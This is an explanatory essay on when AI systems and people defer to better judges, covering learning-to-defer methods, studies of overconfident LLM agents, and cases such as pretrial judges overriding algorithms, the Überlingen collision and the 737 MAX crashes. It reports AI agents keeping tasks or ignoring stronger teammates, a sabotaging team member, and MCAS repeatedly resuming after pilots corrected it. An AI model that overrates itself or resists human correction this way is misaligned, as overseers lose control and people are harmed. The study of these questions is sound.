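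Whether people benefit from an adviser also depends on which of them is stronger. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to improve people's results when they were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. People who are worse at it reject some of the AI's correct answers and accept some of its wrong ones, so they would have done better to accept them all.

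## Tests of AI systems that can defer

People often choose badly between their own answer and a machine's, so some designers let the machine decide which cases to answer itself and which to pass to a person or another machine. To decide well, it needs accurate estimates of its own ability and that of the person or machine it might defer to.

### Learning to defer

The simplest rule is for the system to hand a person every case it is unsure about. Chow (1970) worked out the best version of this rule for a system that can either answer or abstain at a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. But the penalty for handing a case to a person is not fixed, because she may get it wrong too.

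Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) allowed for this in a method called learning to defer. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* sets it out, the system learns how to answer and when to pass a case on at the same time, by minimising the average of

(1 − r) × own loss + r × (expert's loss + c).

Here r is 1 if the system passes the case to the expert and 0 if it answers, and c is the loss added by asking. The best rule is to defer when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus c.

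Suppose a system reads medical scans. It loses 1 point for a wrong reading and 0.05 for asking a doctor. Half the scans are blurred, and the doctor finds these even harder to read than the system does. The other half are clear but show a disease that she knows much better than the system does.

| | System's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss plus cost of asking | If it asks whenever it is less than 80% sure | If it has learned to defer |
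|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 0.40 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | Asks | Answers |
| Clear scan | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | Answers | Asks |

A system that asks when unsure makes the wrong choice between asking and answering on both kinds of scan. Its average loss is 0.30, worse than if it answered everything (0.25) or asked about everything (0.28). Learning to defer reduces the loss to 0.23.

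Even a small underestimate of the doctor can stop the system from deferring to her. She is right about 99% of the clear scans, but if the system estimates her accuracy at below 95%, it will keep them. The machine in the off-switch game made the same comparison using the estimate of the person it started with. A system that learns to defer estimates the expert's accuracy from past cases where it has both the expert's answer and the correct one. That feedback would have corrected A's underestimate of B, but the estimate can go out of date. A system trained on a junior doctor's answers will underrate the consultant who replaces him until someone retrains it.

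A count of errors is hard to minimise directly, so designers train these systems to minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that common substitutes based on confidence can lead to the wrong rule for when to defer, even with unlimited data. They solved this by treating "defer" as one more answer the system can learn to give.

### Deferring in the middle of a task

A system that reads scans makes a separate decision about each one, but an agent built on a language model may take dozens of steps towards one goal, and an early step can rule out later ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains that deferring can therefore lose value as a task goes on.

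Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database and has a 60% chance of succeeding alone. An expert who takes over at the start would succeed 90% of the time. If success is worth 1 and asking her subtracts 0.1, asking at once is worth 0.80. The agent could instead start alone and ask her only if something goes wrong. If she could still succeed 90% of the time at that point, waiting is worth 0.92, because the agent usually doesn't need her. If the agent has already deleted the old records and she could succeed only 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.68.

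By waiting, the agent learns whether it needs help, so waiting is the better policy as long as the expert could still rescue at least 60% of failures. Below 60%, the agent should ask early, even though it knows less, because an accurate warning is of little use after the deletion. The risk of failure alone is also a poor guide, since two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would save one and nothing would save the other.

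*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tests deferral at each step. A small language model chooses each action in a simulated household or maze, but a large model takes over any step where the small model's uncertainty is above a threshold. The paper measures uncertainty from the probabilities that the small model gives to the words of its chosen action. In a trial of 2,411 steps, this measure ranked a mistaken step as more uncertain than a sound one up to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

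In the household tasks, one small model succeeded 68% of the time alone, the large model 78%, and the two together 81%. Across its experiments, the paper reports matching the large model while passing on only about 15% of decisions. But passing on a similar number of steps at random in the household tasks gave 77%, about 70% of the improvement. In the maze, success rose from 86% to 95% with the uncertainty rule and to 93% with random deferral. So most of the benefit came from letting a better model take some of the steps, and less from choosing which ones.

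In ReDAct, the small model also cannot underrate the large one, because the designers decided in advance that the large model had better judgment. The agent accepts the large model's action unconditionally.

### Agents that follow a tool

An agent that decides how far to trust a better judge may simply copy it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked language models to sort scientific papers into 40 subjects from their titles and abstracts. The models could consult a graph neural network, a program that predicted each paper's subject from its content and citation links. They could also request a score indicating when the network was likely to be wrong.

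The main tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. The smallest could barely use the tool. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the network's answer in 60% of cases, and the 3-billion and 7-billion models did so in at least 96%. In 83% of cases the largest model made only one request, for the prediction, and never looked at the warning score. The table shows how often the answers were right when the agent used the 7-billion model, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours shared its subject.

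| Neighbours with the same subject | Agent with the network | Network alone | Agent with no tool | Agent that can look up neighbours' subjects | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% | 13% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% | 93% |

Wang and Vemuri use the gap between the first and last columns of results to measure how much following reduces performance. The gap is 22 points in the bottom row, compared with 12 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Following reduced the larger model's performance most there because the model had become good at using the neighbours' subjects, while the network had not improved.

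This measure overstates the agent's mistake. The agent with the network could not look up neighbours' subjects, because Wang and Vemuri gave that tool to a separate version of the agent. Its alternative was its own reasoning, which was less accurate than the network in every row, so following the network was sensible. The last column also assumes a chooser who already knows which answer is right. Wang and Vemuri estimated that a chooser using information available beforehand, such as the network's confidence, would raise average accuracy from 48% to between 51% and 54%, compared with 66% in the last column.

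Some models lost accuracy by not following the more accurate network. The 1.5-billion model was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network. Two models from other families, Mistral and OLMo, agreed with the network in 53% and 60% of cases. They were right 32% and 36% of the time, while the network, whose answers they could have copied, was right 49% of the time. They may have underestimated the network's reliability or misunderstood its output. The experiment did not measure how reliable they thought it was.

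The study is weak evidence of how larger agents would behave. Even the 7-billion-parameter model is about a tenth the size of the models that Piatrashyn and colleagues call small. Agreement hardly changed between the 3-billion and 7-billion models, so the finding that stronger models defer more depends on the difference between the 1.5-billion and 3-billion models. The instructions also told the agents to consult their tools before answering. Near-total copying appeared again on a second set of articles, but only in Qwen models.

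### Predicting their own success

An agent that overrates itself will keep tasks it should hand over, even if it judges everyone else correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured this overconfidence on 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt. "Discrimination" in the table is the chance that an estimating agent gives a higher estimate to a success than to a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

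| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Suppose the GPT agent has a colleague who solves 60% of such tasks. If the agent trusts its estimate of 73%, it will keep all the tasks when it should pass them to the colleague. Reading the finished work did not help the agents tell successes from failures. It made them slightly worse, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

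The errors were mostly overestimates. On tasks that failed, 62% of the estimates put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while on tasks that succeeded only 11% put it below 30%. Claude was an exception while it was still working. Three-quarters of the way through, its average estimate had dropped to 17%, below its true success rate, but the drop was almost the same on tasks that went on to succeed as on those that went on to fail.

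Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced it from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, a standard statistical correction reduced it to 0.01. An agent corrected this way would know how often it fails, so it could compare itself fairly with a colleague on average. It would still struggle to pick out the tasks to hand over, because the correction doesn't identify which ones it will fail.

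Overconfidence matters only if agents act on it, and Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, show that language models do. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could decline any contract, and half of the contracts were too hard for them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

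Every model overestimated its chances and still did so after repeated failures. Their decisions were close to the best ones given their estimates, so the problem was their estimates. Some models learned to be careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit.

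More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success, although Claude models got better at it with each generation. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning, because the models could otherwise have solved each task before estimating their chances. In a separate test on longer tasks, models that could reason did no better than the others.

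In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 were also overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Requiring agents to keep closer track of their uncertainty reduced their average success rate from 28.6% to 27.0%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps they had taken did.

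These tasks were hard, and people also overestimate their performance on hard tasks, so the figures may exaggerate how overconfident agents are in easier work. Training may help. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that training made models better at predicting their own behaviour. It found no direct evidence that they did this by observing their own workings, but a system needs only accurate predictions to decide when to defer.

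### Choosing among several agents

A system with several agents has to decide which one should answer as well as whether to defer. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a team of three agents, specialised in reasoning, retrieval and coding, each of which assesses whether to pass its task to another. They passed on 218 of 700 tasks, including 10.5% of the easy ones and 41.5% of the hard ones. In 83.5% of these cases, the task went to a more accurate agent. That figure excludes the 482 tasks that agents kept, which is where any mistakes from underrating another agent would be.

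Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, ask when choosing among agents is worthwhile. Their system records how often each agent is right in each domain and picks the one with the best record, allowing for cost. They show that choosing among agents can help only if the agents differ in accuracy or cost. They measure the potential gain by dividing the accuracy of always picking the best agent for each domain by the accuracy of picking at random.

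Researchers tested people and a language model on three levels of mathematics. People were right about 80%, 55% and 44% of the time, and the model 62%, 44% and 51%. If the levels are equally common, picking the better of the two at each level gives 62% accuracy and picking at random gives 56%, a ratio of 1.11. But always relying on people would give 60%, so knowing who is better at each level adds only two percentage points. The ratio can be high even when one agent is best at everything, in which case there is no need to choose case by case. Estimating ability in each domain helps most when different agents are better in different domains.

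An agent's cost can change whether a system picks it. Bhatt and colleagues score each agent by multiplying its accuracy in the domain by its overall accuracy and dividing by its cost. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time in every domain and costs 4, while another is right 50% of the time and costs 1. They score 0.20 and 0.25, so the system picks the second. But if a right answer is worth 10, the first agent yields 5 on average after its cost and the second yields 4. If a right answer is worth 100, they yield 86 and 49, but the system still picks the second because the formula leaves out the value of a right answer. Learning to defer avoids this by adding the cost of asking to the expected loss.

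In an experiment with 80 people, those who could freely hand questions to the model or to another person were right 58% of the time. Those who also received the system's suggestions scored 61%, and those who had to hand over a question after making a mistake scored 65%. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that people are poor at deciding when to hand over. But participants earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 3 points for using the model. On the college questions, the average person could expect 4.4 points from answering alone and at most 2.1 from using the model. Someone who answered every question alone may therefore have been trying to earn more points, without underrating the model.

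### Facing a stronger teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, came closest to testing whether a model will resist deferring to a better judge. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's results on a set of questions and then, for each new question, either answers it or lets the teammate answer. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate.

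Some models still did not always delegate when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, even though they could not do better by answering themselves. On multiple-choice questions, the models' own average accuracy was only about 48%. OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in nearly every version of the game. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone. Only teams with Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the four sets of questions.

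A model might ignore a teammate's perfect record because it underestimates the teammate and attributes the record to luck. Ackerman suggests that training may instead have given some models a habit of answering questions themselves, regardless of what they believe about the teammate. His data can't show which explanation is right, because he inferred the models' beliefs from their choices and did not ask them how accurate they thought the teammate was.

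Teams of models also fail to defer when they know who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, four models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. With a 41.1% loss, a team whose best member scores 80% would score about 47%. Telling the models which of them had the most expertise on a question did not close the gap, although human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, much like the people who treated an unequal partner as an equal. Compromise also limited the damage when one member tried to sabotage the team.

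Two studies measured models' estimates of others' ability but did not let the models act on them. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than other models', while Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. GPT's solutions succeeded more often, by 8 to 13 points, so GPT's preference for them was partly justified. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) has a model answer as an expert or a layman and compares its confidence in each role. Since the same model plays the expert, this shows how it portrays someone more able, not how it would rate an agent that really is stronger.

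None of these tests shows whether an AI system acts against a stronger agent because it underestimates that agent. Each test measures either what a system believes about another agent or what it does, and the other agent is never a rival that can fight back. Ackerman's game could come closer if the experimenter asked each model to estimate its own accuracy and its teammate's before choosing, then corrected only its estimate of the teammate. If the model then began to delegate, its low estimate of the teammate had kept it from delegating before. If it accepted the correction but kept answering by itself, something else would be the cause, perhaps its training.

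## Evidence from wars, courts and cockpits

The stakes in wars, courtrooms and cockpits are real and a rival can fight back, but researchers cannot rerun an event with one belief changed. They have to infer from records what people believed and what would have happened if those people had deferred.

### How sure security officials are

Officials who advise governments on war seldom put numbers on their judgements, and the most important judgements are often secret. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) avoided these problems by surveying 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges. They estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most groups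 over 90% took part, so the results do not come only from officials who were especially keen to participate.

Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

Friedman scored each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such statements are true 57% of the time, answering 90% scores 0.35 on average, whereas answering 50% always scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

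Some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes before the survey reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to 0.25. Nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever statement he put to them. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions totaled 110%. He suggests this tendency may contribute to mutual optimism between rival states.

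If two governments misjudged their chances of winning by this much, the error would rarely be enough to cause a war. It would rule out every settlement that both sides prefer to war only if their combined losses from fighting were less than a tenth of the value of the prize.

Overconfidence is also different from underrating a rival, since an official who is too sure that a rival is strong will give way too readily. Friedman did not ask the officials to rate a rival's strength or compare it with their own, so his survey cannot show how often they misjudge competence. It does cast doubt on theories that officials judge uncertainty well because their work gives them strong reasons to. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one version of the survey.

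The officials might do better at work, where they have more time. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. The size of the gap in his own survey also depends on the questions, because people tend to be most overconfident on hard ones.

### Secret allies

Historians often treat a government's decision to go to war as evidence that it was overoptimistic, which makes it impossible to test whether optimism causes wars. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub's *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, uses a measure that does not depend on whether war broke out: secret alliances that later came to light. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its rival has reason to think, so even a rival that reasons perfectly may underrate it.

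For each pair of states, Bas and Schub estimated the chance of victory that each side would have calculated for itself. They started from a standard index of national capabilities and added each side's allies. A state counts its own secret allies but can only guess at its rival's.

Suppose two states each have a strength of 10 and a secret ally of strength 5, and each estimates its chance of victory as its share of the total strength. Each thinks it has 15 against 10, a 60% chance, so their estimates add up to 120%. If each adds 2 to the other's strength for allies it might be hiding, each estimate falls to 56% and the sum to 111%. If neither has a secret ally but both still add 2, each estimates 45%, which is too pessimistic, and the sum is only 91%.

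Bas and Schub then tested whether militarised disputes were more likely to start when the sum of the two estimates was higher. They controlled for relative power, distance, type of government and existing alliances. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of a dispute from 2.7% to 4.3%. When they used the sum itself, an increase from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the likelihood from 2.6% to 3.1%. These are relative increases of about 60% and 20%, but most pairs of states stayed out of a dispute even when both were too hopeful, as we would expect from the bargaining model.

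Militarised disputes include threats and shows of force, so the figures do not measure the risk of war. Bas and Schub's example, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, ended peacefully. (Chicago Policy Review wrongly says that Serbia started a war.) Serbia expected to face Austria-Hungary without Germany. In March 1909 Germany made clear that it supported Austria-Hungary, Russia stopped backing Serbia, and Serbia gave way. This fits the theory, since the dispute ended once Austria-Hungary's hidden strength was known.

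The method separates a lack of information from conceit or poor reasoning, because the estimates are calculated from treaties and army sizes, with no allowance for wishful thinking. But Bas and Schub did not observe what any leader believed. A government that expects trouble with a neighbour also has good reason to seek a secret ally, so existing tension could explain both the alliance and the dispute. The effect could also be larger than it looks, because some secret alliances never came to light, and pairs of states that had them would wrongly count as having accurate beliefs.

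### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Court records show more clearly what people lose by refusing to defer. In some American cities, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial first see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in one large city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain.

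A judge may override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people than its designers do, and such an override doesn't show how skilled she is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. The judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody could observe this for them.

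The economists could solve this problem because the court assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges faced similar mixes of people. Looking only at defendants whom the algorithm would release, the economists plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested again. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate that 13.8% of the whole group would miss court or be arrested again if released. The line did not have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone in the group. The economists repeated the procedure for other cut-off scores, to match the full range of judges' release rates.

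On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

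The judges even seem to have detained the wrong people. Of the 83% of defendants who went free, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimated rate if everyone were released is 14.7%. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the true rate could be above 15.9%.

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The better judges overrode it about as often as the others, and used the facts in its risk score in much the same way. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a poor guide to risk, and too little to warnings from court staff, for example that a defendant posed a threat to others. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release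 had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they were also 5.6 percentage points less likely to release the unrelated defendants who came next, while the better judges did not change their decisions.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict who did well. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. These comparisons are rough, because judges counted as better unless the data suggested they were at least 90% likely to do worse than the algorithm.

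The better judges may owe some of their success to the conditions they set rather than to better predictions. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment. If these conditions helped defendants stay out of trouble, the judges would look better at picking low-risk people than they were.

Most judges in the study would have done better to defer to the algorithm, but the study does not show that they underrated it, because nobody asked them how accurate they thought it was. Since the weaker judges overrode it no more often than the better ones, they may have overrated what they knew about the defendant. Judges may also have had goals other than low misconduct. Angelova and colleagues tested for this by counting only violent arrests, weighting offences by their harm, and analysing defendants separately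 by race, age and charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Fear of blame could also affect whether people defer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. It is unlikely that their opinion of the algorithm had improved for only those few weeks. The economist Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendations made leniency less risky for judges, who could share the blame with the algorithm if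 a release went wrong.

Experience alone may not correct a judge's mistakes. If someone she releases is later arrested, the arrest goes on record, but she never finds out whether the people she detained would have caused trouble. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the defendants they released, but this would not cover the people they detained.

### Two crews with different rules

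On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The manuals already specified whom each crew should follow. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if a collision is near, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his telephone lines, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

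The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the two aircraft collided. With 43 seconds left, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed at once. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb". Another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller then repeated his order. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

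TCAS was more reliable in those seconds because it was tracking both aircraft, while the controller was also handling a late arrival on another screen. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was coming from the left.

The Tupolev's pilots followed a ranking set by the people who wrote their operations manual, which called the controller's instructions "the most important tool" and TCAS an additional instrument. The recording doesn't show that the pilots themselves thought TCAS less reliable than the controller. The Boeing's operator told its crews to follow TCAS, so both crews did what their procedures required. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, lists the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advice among the immediate causes. Among the underlying causes, it lists international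 and company rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The table shows what would have happened if the crews had followed other rules.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level unless the controller tells it to move |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They separate | They separate |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | They collide | They separate |

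The planes would not have collided if both crews had put TCAS first, because one would have climbed while the other descended. They would also have missed each other if both crews had put the controller first, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

A better rule can therefore make things worse while only some crews follow it. Suppose a share f of crews follow TCAS over a controller, and the rest do only what the controller says. If a controller sends one aircraft in the direction that TCAS has chosen for the other, both will go that way with probability

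f(1 − f).

This probability is zero if no crews follow TCAS or all of them do. It rises from 9% when 10% of crews follow TCAS to a peak of 25% when half do.

The danger was known before Überlingen. James Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* recounts how two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided in January 2001 after a trainee controller's instruction to one of them contradicted TCAS. About three months after Überlingen, the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to make TCAS advice binding, and the agency amended its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if the controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft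 until the conflict is over.

The case for following TCAS over a controller rests on its timing as well as its accuracy. It tells a crew to climb or descend only when a collision may be about 35 seconds away, by which time the controller has usually failed to keep the aircraft apart. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's design then allows "only one procedure", which is to follow the TCAS instruction. A crew that stops to compare that instruction with the controller's uses up the time it needs to escape, and the other aircraft's crew is relying on it to comply with TCAS.

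TCAS also relied on both crews obeying it. In the last 22 seconds, it directed the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. It could reverse its advice when a crew went the wrong way, but the version then in use did not do so when two aircraft stayed at nearly the same height, as these did. Its designers later changed this, so a crew that disobeys TCAS is now less likely to cause a collision.

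### Automation that would not give way

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 show the danger of giving automation priority. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

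On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. He corrected it more than 20 times. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS stopped whenever the captain corrected it but, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it took no account of the correction and started again.

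Pilots could overrule MCAS permanently by switching off the electric motors that adjusted the tail. The day before Flight 610, a different crew had done this on the same aircraft, with the same fault, and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the crew of Flight 610 had to work out what was happening while several other warnings were going off. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within about four seconds. Its designers had overrated both the pilots' ability to step in and the reliability of a single sensor.

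In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about the switches that cut power to the tail motors, and used them. But by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. They appear to have turned the motors back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The crew had the formal authority to override MCAS, but could not use it effectively in the time they had.

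Before regulators let the aircraft fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay off if they disagree. The comparison cannot show which sensor is faulty, but the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Boeing also limited MCAS to acting once each time the angle becomes too steep, and limited its strength so that pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the controls.

The same remedy would not work for TCAS. When two aircraft are on a collision course, doing nothing is not safe, and each crew needs to know what the other will do. A fixed rule lets them know, so it is worth having even if TCAS is occasionally wrong. On the 737 MAX there was no second crew to coordinate with, so the pilots gained nothing from a system that kept activating after they countered it. Of the three designs for deference compared earlier, both cases favour the one that fixes in advance who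 decides in certain situations. The cases differ in who should decide, but in both the rule needs an exception that people can use in the seconds available.
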